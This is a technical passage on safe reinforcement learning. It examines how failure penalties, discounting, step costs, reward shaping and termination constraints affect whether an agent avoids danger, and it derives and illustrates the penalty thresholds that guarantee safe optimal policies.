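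A high γ also has drawbacks, including unstable training and slow convergence, according to Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024) in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*. In their three-state example, the agent with the best discounted return loops forever, losing a little on each lap, and so has the worst possible undiscounted return "regardless of how close the discount factor is to one". That result depends on one of the rewards being equal to γ, which means the problem changes with the discount factor. If that reward were fixed at any number below 1, a high enough γ would get the agent out of the loop.

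Without discounting, a large enough one-off penalty makes minimizing the probability of failure the optimal policy's first priority, but the problem becomes harder to solve. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies agents that must reach a target without failing on the way. It notes that its undiscounted Bellman equation is not guaranteed to be a contraction, so value iteration may not reduce the errors in the value estimates.

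Another option is to keep γ and let the penalty grow by a factor of 1/γ at each step. This cancels the discount, since pγ⁻ᵀ · γᵀ = p. But the state then has to include the time, and at γ = 0.9 the penalty is about 37,600 times its original size after 100 steps.

Measuring risk by how much the return varies would not help either. The return under option B has no variance, because the agent always dies at the same time. Geibel and Wysotzki found something similar in their grid world, where a policy that headed for the error states as fast as possible had no more variance than one that headed for the goals.

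A designer who has to keep the discount can compensate by setting a stricter limit on total cost. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much stricter it must be when an agent incurs a cost for every unsafe step up to a time T. Suppose a limit keeps the probability of any unsafe step at or below δ without discounting. With discounting, the same limit only guarantees a probability at or below δκ, where κ is the average of γ⁻ᵏ over k = 0, 1, …, T. For δ = 5% and T = 50, κ is about 1.3 at γ = 0.99, so the bound rises to 6.5%. At γ = 0.9, κ is about 38, which puts the bound above 100%, so the limit no longer guarantees anything.

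Dividing the allowance by κ restores the original guarantee. At γ = 0.9, this means planning for a risk of 0.13% to guarantee a risk of at most 5%, which could rule out many policies that are safe enough. Mestres and colleagues still used a γ below 1 in their experiments with a humanoid robot and a drone, because it worked better in practice. The guarantee also holds only up to time T. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) has a similarly limited guarantee. With enough slack in the constraints, the agent stays safe with the desired probability, but only up to a horizon the designer chooses.

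### The danger moves to another hazard

Suppose an agent must choose between two routes whose outcomes are immediate, so discounting has no effect. Route A gives a reward of 10 and has a 0.1 chance of ending in hazard A. Route B gives a reward of 9 and has a 0.4 chance of ending in hazard B. Both hazards are fatal, but the designer is worried about hazard A and raises only its penalty, p, leaving the penalty for hazard B at 1.

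Route A is worth 10 − 0.1p and route B is worth 9 − 0.4 = 8.6, so the agent switches to route B when p exceeds 14. The agent's chance of ending in hazard A falls from 0.1 to zero, but its total chance of failure rises from 0.1 to 0.4.

In the exchange argument, every term that p does not multiply counts as task return. Here that includes the penalty for hazard B, so the argument applies only to the risk of hazard A. Task return in this sense falls from 10 to 8.6, and a rise in the risk of hazard B counts as a loss of return like any other.

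The obvious remedy is to use the same penalty p for both hazards. Route A is then worth 10 − 0.1p and route B 9 − 0.4p, so the agent stays on route A however large p is. If one hazard is worse, the designer can raise both penalties in a fixed ratio. The exchange argument then applies to the weighted sum of the two risks. If the penalty for A is w times the penalty for B, this sum is 0.1w on route A and 0.4 on route B, so the agent takes route B at large penalties when w is above 4.

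That may be the right choice. If hazard A destroys a building and hazard B destroys only the robot, a designer might well accept losing four robots for each building saved. The failure probability counts both accidents equally, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.4 doesn't by itself mean that the agent is doing more harm. The penalties should be in the same ratio as the harms, and raising only one penalty always changes their ratio.

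Raising penalties together also requires a complete list of hazards. A hazard the designer leaves out has a penalty of zero. If hazard B were missing from the list in this example, the agent would switch to route B at an even lower value, p = 10.

### A penalty on every step makes ending the episode attractive

A penalty for each step in an unsafe state encourages the agent to take the quickest way out, even if that way is fatal. Suppose an agent is five steps from safety and receives a penalty of c for each step, with no discounting. It can also reach a fatal exit in one step, for a penalty of c plus a one-off penalty of 20. The total penalty is 5c for reaching safety and c + 20 for the fatal exit, so raising c above 5 makes the fatal exit optimal.

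The agent loses 5c by walking to safety and c + 20 by taking the exit, which kills it, so it prefers the exit once c exceeds 5. At c = 4, it walks to safety and loses 20 rather than 24. At c = 6, it takes the exit and loses 26 rather than 30. The larger penalty reduces the number of penalised steps from five to one, but the agent now dies. The monotonicity result covers the failure probability only when the penalty is on failure, and here it is on time.

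The problem is more severe for an agent that could go on forever. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) states that in undiscounted tasks, an optimal agent never ends the episode if some loop of states has a positive total reward, because it can collect that reward without limit. It always ends the episode if every loop has a negative total. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step by patrolling an unsafe corridor. With a penalty of 0.9 per step, it patrols forever. With a penalty of 1.1 per step, it would lose 0.1 per step without end, so if the only way out is fatal, it takes that exit, however large the one-off penalty for dying.

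Similar incentives can arise by accident. In imitation learning, an agent learns from demonstrations, often by first learning a reward function from them. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of tests for such algorithms, explains that many implementations wrongly give terminal states a value of zero. The agent then ends episodes early if the learned rewards are negative and prolongs them if they are positive. The test for this has three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third, which ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version of the test and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards stopping does very well in the negative version and fails in the positive one, so testing it only on tasks where stopping early is correct would not reveal the bias.

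One remedy is to raise the fatal penalty along with the step charge. In the five-step example, the fatal penalty has to exceed 4c. With discounting, a single ratio of fatal penalty to step charge works for a route of any length, because all charges after the current step add up to at most γc/(1 − γ), which is 9c at γ = 0.9 and 99c at γ = 0.99. If the agent has no other negative rewards to escape, a fatal penalty above this amount removes the incentive to die. Without discounting, no fixed ratio is enough, because the route to safety may be arbitrarily long.

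The charge can instead continue after death, as in Thomas and colleagues' formulation, so the agent can't avoid it by dying. At γ = 0.9, walking to safety incurs a discounted total of about 4.1c, while dying incurs 10c plus the one-off penalty.

Yin and colleagues treat the terminal state's value as tunable, and they find the exact value at which a discounted agent switches between preferring short and long episodes in a deterministic MDP with constant reward. With a reward of −c per step, the agent prefers short episodes when the terminal value is above −c/(1 − γ) and long ones when it is below. At γ = 0.9 this boundary is −10c, and discounting its size by one step gives the 9c above. They advise staying above the boundary because they want to maximise the undiscounted return, which every extra step lowers. If the terminal state is fatal, the designer needs a value below the boundary so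 that the agent prefers long episodes.

Their bounds for varying rewards are much looser. With γ = 0.9, deterministic transitions and rewards between 1 and 2, a terminal value below about −26 is enough to keep the agent going for ever in a 10-state problem where that is possible. With 50 states, the figure is about −1,750. These penalties are sufficient but may be far larger than necessary.

A single terminal value also assigns the same value to good and bad endings. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) raises this objection to algorithms that learn an explicit reward for the terminal state. The learned reward removes the bias towards stopping, but if an episode can end in several ways and only some of them complete the task, the agent may not learn to tell the successful endings from the others.

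Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, analyse a less obvious version of the problem. They trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to work on the Moon, with a method called constraints as terminations. When the robot exceeds a limit, such as the maximum torque in a joint, the method multiplies its reward for that step and all later steps by 1 − δ, where δ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the size of the violation. In expectation, this is the same as ending the episode with probability δ.

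The factor 1 − δ shrinks penalties as well as rewards, so violating a limit in itself improves the robot's expected future total only when that total is negative. Suppose the robot expects future rewards of 3 and future penalties of 5 for using power, a total of −2. A violation with δ = 0.25 raises this to −1.5, and one with δ = 1 raises it to zero. If the robot instead expected rewards of 5 and penalties of 3, a violation with δ = 0.25 would reduce its total from 2 to 1.5.

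A violation also shrinks the other penalties. With δ = 0.25, each unit of power penalty lowers the robot's reward by only 0.75, and with δ = 1 it doesn't lower the reward at all. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues stress that the penalised and constrained quantities tend to rise together. High torque uses a lot of power, so a torque violation reduces the penalty on the behaviour that caused it.

They solve this by making every reward non-negative. Instead of subtracting a penalty for power use ψ, they add a reward proportional to exp(−ψ/μ), where μ is a constant. This reward is largest when the robot uses no power and falls towards zero as power use rises. The total future reward can then never be negative, so a violation cannot increase it. A violation still weakens the incentive to save power, because the factor 1 − δ also multiplies the new reward.

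In simulation, the resulting robot broke none of its hard limits, for which δ = 1. It spent as little as a tenth of the time over its soft limits that a robot trained without constraints did. Some soft violations are to be expected, because δ for a soft limit never exceeded 0.25 and a high enough task reward outweighs that penalty.

Non-negative rewards also have a drawback, because they encourage the agent to prolong the episode. This does little harm when the agent has to hold a pose until the end of a ten-second episode, but it could make an agent delay finishing a task when completion ends the episode.

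Constraints as terminations can also shift danger from one hazard to another. When the robot exceeds several limits at once, δ depends only on the worst violation. A robot already moving too fast, with δ = 0.2, can let its feet slip on loose soil without further penalty, as long as slipping alone would not push δ above 0.2.

### Potential-based shaping cancels itself

Reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to help an agent learn faster, can easily change what the agent learns. Klassen (2016) describes an earlier experiment in a set of slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. A simulated cyclist earned extra reward for riding towards a goal and lost nothing for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

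Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward for a move from s to s′ the amount

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Their theorem is that this leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the potential function. To prove it, add up the discounted shaping rewards over N steps:

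Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), with t running from 0 to N − 1

The sum telescopes because each step adds a term for the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts the same term for leaving that state. As N grows, γᴺΦ(s_N) tends to zero, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state but not on the agent's actions. Every policy's value therefore changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

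Suppose a fatal state has a potential of −100, every other state has a potential of 0, and γ = 0.9. Entering the fatal state then adds 0.9 × (−100) − 0 = −90 to the agent's reward. The agent stays there, and each further step adds 0.9 × (−100) + 100 = 10. Discounted to the moment of entry, these later rewards total 0.9 × 10/(1 − 0.9) = 90, so they completely cancel the penalty.

With this potential, the direct route in the earlier three-choice example is still worth 8, so the agent still takes it and has a 20% chance of dying. An ordinary one-off penalty of 90 would have lowered the direct route's value to −10, and the agent would have taken the detour, worth 4.05. Making the potential a thousand times larger changes nothing, because the net penalty is zero at every size. The monotonicity result does not apply here because it assumes that no part of the penalty is cancelled.

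Giving negative potentials to states near the danger does not help either. If a state next to the fatal one has a potential of −50 and the discount factor is 0.9, the agent loses 45 on entering it and gains 50 on leaving it for a state with potential 0. Discounted by one step, that gain is worth 45, which cancels the loss.

Such a potential can still change how an agent learns. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that an agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates as an agent that has no shaping rewards but starts with the potential added to its Q-values. A low potential near a hazard thus acts as an initial guess that the area is bad, which experience then corrects.

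The cancellation fails if the simulation stops when the agent dies, because the agent never receives the later shaping rewards. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, traces this to the term γᴺΦ(s_N), which does not vanish when N is finite. In his example, an agent chooses between two terminal states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, they are worth 1000γ and 100 + 10γ after shaping, so the agent wrongly picks the first whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

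His remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an episode stops, including states where it runs out of time. Setting only the last shaping reward to zero isn't enough, because differences in potential between the states just before the end would still affect the choice. Klassen also requires a potential of zero in the absorbing state when γ = 1. Without that condition, entering the fatal state in the example above would incur a penalty of 100 that later shaping rewards would not offset.

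Setting the fatal state's potential to zero, however, removes the deterrent, because shaping then adds no penalty for entering it from a state with potential 0. If the designer leaves the potential at −100 and the episode ends at death, the agent faces a one-off penalty of 90 and takes the detour. If the episode continues after death, the same shaping function has no effect on the optimal policy. Whether the agent takes the dangerous route then depends on whether the programmer ends the episode at death. For a designer who wants to deter the agent, it is safer to apply an ordinary penalty on entry and give the fatal state a reward of zero from then on.

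## If failure can be avoided entirely, how large must the penalty be?

When transitions are deterministic and some policy never fails, a large enough penalty makes every optimal policy safe. Massiani and colleagues prove this and give a formula for a sufficient penalty. Above that threshold, an agent that starts in a viable state never fails and collects as much task return as any policy can without failing. In theory, raising the penalty further does no harm.

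In a finite MDP, such a penalty exists because, from a viable state, raising p lowers the value of every failing policy without limit and leaves the value of safe policies unchanged. A safe policy is therefore optimal once p is large enough. Finding the threshold this way would require comparing all the policies, but the formula needs only a few facts about the problem, mainly how long a doomed agent can last, what it can earn in that time and how low a safe agent's return can be.

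("Doomed" is the right word here. With deterministic transitions, every policy that starts outside the viability kernel fails.)

### Leaving the kernel must be worth less than staying

An agent must stay in the viability kernel to avoid failure forever. Massiani and colleagues assume that an agent outside the kernel, which is doomed, fails within a bounded time. Let N be the largest number of moves an agent can make after the move that leaves the kernel, counting the fatal one. If N = 0, leaving the kernel is itself fatal. N always exists in a finite deterministic MDP, because a doomed agent can never visit the same state twice. If it could, it could repeat the loop forever and never fail. So N is at most the number of doomed states.

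An example is the agent with γ = 0.9 that can earn 0.1 per step by staying put, for a discounted total of 1. Suppose its two risky routes are replaced by a slide that is certain to kill it. The move onto the slide earns 1, and so does each of the N moves down it, the last of which is fatal. With N = 9, the slide is worth 6.51 before any penalty, so an unpenalised agent takes it.

The proof compares the value of leaving with the value of staying, using five quantities:

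- r_out is the highest reward for a move that leaves the kernel.
- r_in is the lowest reward for a move that stays in it.
- R is the highest reward for a move by a doomed agent, or zero if all such rewards are negative.
- U is the highest value of any doomed state, including the penalty.
- m is the best return that a safe policy can achieve from the worst viable state.

A move out of the kernel is worth at most r_out + γU. A move that stays inside, followed by the best safe policy, is worth at least r_in + γm. Now suppose that

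r_out + γU < r_in + γm

(If leaving the kernel is immediately fatal, −p replaces γU.) Then, in every viable state, any move that leaves has a lower Q∗ than some move that stays. Optimal policies only take actions with the highest Q∗, so no optimal policy leaves the kernel.

If an optimal policy for the penalised problem is safe, it is also optimal for the constrained task. A safe policy never incurs the penalty, so its value in the penalised problem equals its task return. The optimal policy must therefore have the highest task return of all safe policies.

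Massiani and colleagues call the inequality the zeroth-order condition because it compares the values of different states directly. Their own proof compares an unsafe policy with one that copies it until its last moment in the kernel and then switches to a safe backup. Both policies collect the same rewards before the switch, and the condition ensures that the backup does better afterwards. This proof is longer, but it also works in continuous time.

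It remains to show that a large enough p makes the inequality true. A doomed agent makes at most N moves, earns at most R on each and incurs the penalty on the Nth at the latest. So

U ≤ R(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ) − pγᴺ⁻¹

The right-hand side falls without limit as p grows, while r_in + γm doesn't change. Substituting this bound into the condition and solving for p gives the threshold

p∗ = [ r_out − r_in + γR(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ) − γm ] / γᴺ

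If the penalty exceeds p∗, every optimal policy avoids failure when started from any viable state. The published formula looks slightly different because its penalty comes one step later and the agent can collect one last reward in the failure state.

The published version also requires R to be zero or more but doesn't state this. If every doomed move has a negative reward, a negative R would count N of these rewards, but an agent that dies quickly receives only a few of them. Setting R to zero in that case corrects this.

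### What each term contributes

On the slide, r_out and R are 1, r_in is 0.1 and m is 1. The formula then simplifies to p∗ = 9(0.9⁻ᴺ − 1), which is about 2.1 for N = 2, 14 for N = 9 and 600 for N = 40. These figures are exact because the slide gives the maximum reward at every step and lasts as long as possible.

The first part, r_out − r_in, is the immediate gain from leaving the kernel. The next term is the most the agent can earn between leaving and failing. The term −γm accounts for the value the agent gives up by leaving. If even the worst viable state has a high value, m is large and a smaller penalty is enough. If m is negative, this term raises the threshold. Dividing by γᴺ compensates for the discounting of a penalty that may be N steps away.

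For most problems, the formula overestimates the penalty needed. It combines the state where leaving safety is most rewarding with the state where staying safe is least rewarding, even though the two may be far apart. It also assumes that an agent that can no longer avoid failure earns the highest reward on every move and still takes as long as possible to fail. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs are often hard to obtain in practice, and they value the formula mainly for showing what increases the required penalty.

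The theorem extends to failures from which the agent can recover, but the threshold is higher because the agent may continue to collect reward after it fails. Discounting limits this extra reward, so a finite penalty can still outweigh it.

### Short-sighted agents need much larger penalties

The factor 1/γᴺ grows exponentially with N, and faster when γ is small. The table shows its effect on the slide with N = 9.

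| Discount factor γ | Value of staying put | Value of the slide, without penalty | Weight of the penalty, γ⁹ | Threshold penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.00 | 0.002 | 921 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 2.48 | 0.010 | 222 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 6.51 | 0.387 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 9.56 | 0.914 | none needed |

At γ = 0.5, the slide is worth only 2, but the agent gives a penalty nine steps away 0.2% of its full weight, so the penalty must be several hundred times what the agent gains from the slide. At γ = 0.99, the agent stays off the slide without any penalty, because 0.1 per step forever is worth more to it than ten rewards of 1.

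A slower death calls for a larger penalty, even though the designer presumably doesn't mind it more, simply because the agent receives the penalty later and has longer to earn rewards in the meantime.

A designer who can recognise a doomed state early can use a much smaller penalty by applying it there. With N = 40 and γ = 0.9, a penalty on the fatal move at the bottom of the slide has to exceed 600, while a penalty on the first move onto the slide only has to exceed 8.9. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise that, if one doomed state leads to another, the designer should penalise the one that comes first. For a car approaching a pedestrian, the penalty then applies when the car can no longer stop in time, rather than when it hits the pedestrian.

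This requires knowing which states are doomed. If the designer penalises a viable state by mistake, some safe policies incur the penalty too, and the agent may give up the best of them.

Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, allow the designer to replace the cost of failure with other costs, provided that, from any viable state, a policy's expected cost is positive if and only if the policy is unsafe. They note that costs which arrive earlier can lower the necessary penalty, while a cost on failure alone requires a penalty that grows exponentially with the length of the longest doomed path. They also restate the original theorem in optimisation terms, with the discounted risk as an "exact penalty function", meaning that a finite penalty solves the constrained problem exactly.

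Without discounting, the required penalty no longer grows exponentially. For deterministic tasks, Nangue Tasse and colleagues set the reward for entering an unsafe state below the lowest reward minus the highest, times the diameter. The diameter is the largest expected number of steps to an absorbing state under any policy that is sure to reach one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the diameter is 10, the reward for failing must be below −10. Doubling the diameter doubles the required penalty, whereas on the slide at γ = 0.9, going from N = 20 to N = 40 raises the threshold from about 65 to 600.

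### A robot on a shelf

Massiani and colleagues work through an example in continuous time. A robot drives along a shelf of length 1 at a speed of 0.2, so it takes 5 units of time to cross. If it drives over the ledge at one end, it falls for a time T_f and breaks. The reward function is badly designed. The robot loses 1 per unit of time on the shelf until it reaches the far end, where the losses stop, but it earns 1 per unit of time while falling.

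In continuous time, a reward at time t has weight e^(−t/τ), where τ is the agent's time-scale. A small τ corresponds to a small γ.

Consider a robot at the ledge. Driving to the far end is worth −τ(1 − e^(−5/τ)), because it pays for 5 units of time and nothing after that. Falling is worth τ(1 − e^(−T_f/τ)) − pe^(−T_f/τ), which is what it earns in the air minus the discounted penalty. Driving to the far end is better when

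p > τ(2 − e^(−5/τ))e^(T_f/τ) − τ

With τ = 1 and T_f = 1, driving away is worth −0.993 and falling is worth 0.632 − 0.368p, so driving away is better when the penalty p exceeds about 4.42. The continuous-time version of the general formula gives the same threshold, so the bound is exact here. The threshold rises to 13.7 if the fall takes 2 units of time and to 39 if it takes 3.

A penalty slightly below the threshold still leaves the robot in danger on much of the shelf. With no penalty, the robot drives off from anywhere on the 55% of the shelf nearest the ledge. At p = 4, about 10% below the threshold, it still drives off from the nearest 32%. The rest of the shelf is safe, so a designer who tested the robot only from the middle would wrongly conclude that the penalty was large enough.

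The threshold depends on the time-scale as follows, with T_f = 1:

| Time-scale τ | Threshold penalty |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 4,405 |
| 0.25 | 27 |
| 1 | 4.4 |
| 1.5 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 5.0 |
| no discounting | 6 |

A very short-sighted robot needs an enormous penalty, for the same reason as the agent on the slide. The threshold also rises slowly when τ is large, because a far-sighted robot gives more weight to the losses on the way to safety. Without discounting, the robot loses 5 by crossing the shelf and gains 1 by falling, so the penalty has to exceed 6.

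The rise is much steeper if the losses never stop. Suppose that a safe agent pays a cost of c at every step for ever, while a doomed agent neither earns nor pays anything before the penalty. The discrete formula then gives

p∗ = c / [(1 − γ)γᴺ]

For N = 9, the required penalty is 248c at γ = 0.6, 26c at γ = 0.9 and 109c at γ = 0.99. It is smallest when the discount factor is N/(N + 1), which here is 0.9. A lower γ discounts the delayed penalty too heavily, while a higher γ gives too much weight to the endless costs of staying safe. Making an agent more far-sighted can therefore increase the penalty needed when the agent keeps incurring costs in the safe region.

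Designers often include a small step cost to make an agent hurry, but this can accidentally make failure attractive. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation with Provable Guarantees* (2026) reports an example from an early version of its navigation experiments. One planning method assumed low costs for untried actions, and the failure state had no future costs, so the planner steered toward failure. Adding a penalty for dead ends solved the problem. The paper nevertheless considers it more robust to remove routes into the crash state from the planner's options than to rely on a learned value function to reflect the cost of failure.

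### Where the designer puts the rewards

The penalty an agent needs depends on the rest of the reward function, which the designer also chooses. Massiani and colleagues show how much this matters in a rough simulation of a satellite. The state is the satellite's distance from a planet and its velocity towards or away from the planet. A weak thruster can push in either direction. The satellite crashes if the distance falls to 1 and goes out of radio range if the distance rises to 15. The task is to settle at a distance of 10. They divided the states into a grid of 401 by 301 points and solved the problem exactly by value iteration, with γ = 0.6.

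The first reward function gives 1 when the satellite is at rest at a distance of 10 and 0 otherwise. The satellite can reach that point from every viable state but from no doomed state. It is therefore safe even without a penalty, and any positive penalty satisfies the zeroth-order condition.

Next, they gave the reward for any distance between 9 and 11, regardless of velocity. The necessary penalty rose to 111, because a satellite speeding through that band towards certain failure now earned rewards on the way. Such a reward can nevertheless look like a sensible way to guide the satellite to the right place.

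A third version penalized moving at a speed of 2 or more by 1, and also penalized using the thruster. These penalties discourage reckless flying, but they also apply to satellites that could still avoid failure by braking. Some viable states therefore had lower values than some doomed ones until the failure penalty reached 136.

The largest reward in the second version is 1, so the penalty had to be about a hundred times larger. The low discount factor explains much of this, since at γ = 0.6 a penalty nine steps away has only 1% of its full weight. (Their penalty arrives one step after the fatal move. Charged on the move itself, the two figures would be about 67 and 82.)

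The zeroth-order condition implies that positive rewards inside the kernel and negative rewards outside it never raise the threshold and may lower it. Reversing either sign makes doomed states more attractive relative to viable ones. A designer rarely knows exactly where the kernel's boundary lies, but may know that some states are certainly viable and others certainly doomed. It is safest to put positive rewards only in the states known to be viable and negative rewards only in those known to be doomed.

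This often conflicts with reward shaping, which spreads rewards over many states to guide a learning agent. Both of the badly placed reward functions in the satellite example spread rewards this way.

### When the penalty continues for ever

Thomas and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that receive −C at every step after failing. Their bound uses only the reward range, r_min to r_max, and a horizon H. They assume that an unsafe action leads to a violation within H steps. For a car, H is roughly the time it needs to stop.

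The derivation again compares the best possible result of an unsafe action with the worst possible result of a safe one. After an unsafe action, the agent receives at most H rewards of r_max and then −C for ever, for a total of at most

[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ]/(1 − γ)

After a safe action, the agent can stay safe for ever. Even if it receives the lowest reward at every step, its total is r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is certain to be better if this exceeds the first total. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and rearranging gives

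C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

Here H has to include the unsafe action itself. Thomas and colleagues word their assumption so that H starts one step later, in the irrecoverable state, and with that definition the exponent should be H + 1.

For rewards between 0 and 1 and H = 10, C has to exceed about 1.87 at γ = 0.9 but only 0.11 at γ = 0.99. Most of this difference arises because the penalty repeats forever, which adds up to far more when γ is high. The equivalent one-off penalties, γC/(1 − γ), are about 16.8 and 10.5 respectively. As γ approaches 1, the one-off penalty approaches 10, the most the agent can earn in ten steps.

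This is the same threshold that the formula for p∗ gives when the designer knows only the range of the rewards, with r_out and R set to r_max, r_in to r_min, m to r_min/(1 − γ) and N to H − 1. Because it uses so little information, the bound can be looser. On the slide with N = 9, where staying put gives a reward of 0.1 and every move down gives 1, the two bounds are equal, at about 14. If the best safe policy instead received 0.5 per step and only a worse policy received 0.1, the bound of Thomas and colleagues would not change, although a smaller penalty would be enough to deter the agent.

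The threshold can be negative. With rewards between 0.9 and 1, H = 10 and γ = 0.9, it is about −0.71. The agent would avoid failure even if it received 0.7 per step after failing, because it can always earn at least 0.9 per step by staying safe. An alive bonus works the same way, by raising the reward for staying safe.

Unlike the formula for p∗, this bound needs no correction when all rewards are negative, because the penalty continues after death and the agent can't escape it by dying quickly.

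### Using values to detect danger

Once the penalty is large enough, an action's value also shows whether it is safe. Under the penalty of Thomas and colleagues, every unsafe action has a value below r_min/(1 − γ), so any action with at least that value is safe. They apply this to agents whose model of the dynamics is uncertain. For each action, the model gives a set of possible next states that includes the true one, and the agent assumes the worst of them, so it never overestimates the action's value. If at least one action's estimate still reaches r_min/(1 − γ), the action with the highest estimate is safe. In unfamiliar regions, the set of possible next states may have to be so large that no action's estimate reaches this threshold.

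Massiani and colleagues use the same idea to find the whole viability kernel. If the satellite receives no rewards, only a penalty of 1 for failing, its value is zero in every viable state and negative in every doomed one, so comparing values with zero separates the two groups. But at γ = 0.6, a cut-off only about 0.005 below zero no longer separates them, so modest errors in the values would misclassify some states. With the costs for speed and thrust, the cut-off had to lie between −4.54 and −4.53, a range nobody could have guessed in advance.

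Reachability methods look for the same set without summing rewards. As *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) describes, they give each state a number that is positive when the state is unsafe, and find the policy that minimizes the highest number the agent will reach. If that maximum is zero or less, the agent can stay safe. The size of the task rewards doesn't affect this result, but the agent needs a second value function for the task.

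### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies only from viable states. If there are none, every policy fails, whatever the penalty. *The Weakest Link* (2026) relies on a similar condition in training language models to reason under a limit on their worst-case cost. It studies a penalty of n for exceeding the limit as n grows without bound. Its result requires at least one policy that meets the limit and has a finite return. To satisfy this condition, the paper sets the limit high enough that many of the correct answers from an imitation-trained model meet it. If no policy could meet the limit, every policy would incur the unbounded penalty.

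A finite deterministic MDP always has a bound on the time to failure, but the bound may be too large to be useful. With 1,000 doomed states in a row, the factor 1/γᴺ is about 23,000 even at γ = 0.99. In continuous models, the bound may not exist. Massiani and colleagues mention a standard model of two-legged walking in which a robot that is certain to fall may take infinitely many steps before it does. They also cite a study of honeybees, which slow down during landing in a way that mathematically would never bring them to the surface, though real bees extend their legs and land. Massiani and colleagues conclude that such models are useful for control but unrealistic close to the boundary of the kernel, where a real system fails in finite time.

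*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline with Limited Violation Data* (2026) relies on the same assumption for agents that learn from recorded data. It gives each state a discounted measure of danger and guarantees a margin between the values for doomed and harmless states. The margin contains the factor γᴴ, which shrinks as the delay before failure grows, so a long delay makes the two kinds of state harder to tell apart.

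The theorem also assumes that the agent finds an exactly optimal policy. In practice, a neural network usually estimates the values, and changing its estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others. A huge penalty on doomed states can therefore distort the estimates for viable ones, which the theorem treats as independent. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety in this case. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best, since very large ones can cause numerical problems and poor exploration. Experiments with learning agents can test this expectation.

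Some popular learning algorithms also give the agent a bonus for acting randomly. Even an exactly optimal policy then gives every action a positive probability, so no finite penalty makes it completely safe. However, Massiani and colleagues showed in 2025 that a large enough finite penalty makes the policy's most probable action safe in every viable state.

Finally, the proof requires safe policies to have no risk. A limit of zero risk removes some actions from the MDP and leaves an ordinary MDP inside the kernel. A limit that allows some risk can't be imposed just by removing actions, and a penalty can't always replace it. Massiani and colleagues expect their theorem to extend to random disturbances if the agent can stay safe whatever the disturbances are. If the agent can't do so from any state, they expect penalties to make its policy worse at its task.

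## How large must the penalty be when some risk cannot be avoided?

If every policy carries some risk, no penalty can rule out failure. The best a designer can get is a policy with the lowest attainable failure probability, which we call "safe" in this section. Without discounting, a large enough penalty makes every optimal policy safe. With discounting, it makes optimal policies minimize discounted risk instead, so the agent may still prefer certain failure later to a smaller chance of failure now.

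The proof works because a finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies. Fix a start state. Let B be the difference between the highest and lowest task returns of these policies, and let δ be the difference between the lowest risk and the next lowest. (Without discounting, ρ is the failure probability, and the task has to end eventually so that the returns are finite.) Now compare a policy π₀ that has the lowest risk with any policy π that has a higher one:

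V^π₀ − V^π = (G^π₀ − G^π) + p(ρ^π − ρ^π₀) ≥ −B + pδ

If p exceeds B/δ, the right-hand side is positive, so π is not optimal. Any penalty above the largest value of B/δ over all start states works for all of them.

In the three-choice example, task returns range from 1 to 8, so B = 7. The lowest discounted risk is 0, for staying put, and the next lowest is 0.0405, for the detour. The bound is therefore 7/0.0405, or about 173, while the true threshold is about 165. The bound is slightly too high because B includes the return of the direct route, but the detour is the last policy to become worse than staying put as the penalty grows.

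Suppose the agent can no longer stay put. The detour then has the lowest risk, and the threshold falls from 165 to 1.91, the penalty at which the agent abandons the direct route. The bound is exact because only two policies remain. The agent now faces at least a 5% chance of death, so a low threshold doesn't mean that the resulting policy is safe in the everyday sense.

### Rare failures and enormous bounds

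B/δ can be far larger than necessary. Suppose an agent almost always arrives at a junction where it chooses between a task worth 10 and one worth nothing, with no danger either way. One time in a million, it instead arrives at a ledge, where it can jump for a reward of 1 and a 50% chance of death, or walk away safely for no reward.

Measured from the start state, B is about 10. The choice at the ledge changes the failure probability by only 0.0000005, so B/δ is about 20 million. But an agent at the ledge gains 1 by jumping and adds 0.5 to its risk of failure, so any penalty above 2 will stop it from jumping. The bound is much larger because it divides the reward that depends on the choice at the junction by the risk that depends on the choice at the ledge, although no decision trades one for the other.

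When the designer has a full model of the MDP, the deviation test described earlier gives the exact threshold. The threshold is the test's lower limit for the policy with the highest task return among those with the lowest risk.

The true threshold can also be enormous. If a short cut gains a reward of 1 and adds a one-in-a-million chance of death, the agent takes it until the penalty exceeds a million. To reach the lowest attainable risk, the agent must give up any amount of return for any reduction in risk, however small. People who drive to work don't follow that rule, because they accept a small risk of death for the benefits of the trip.

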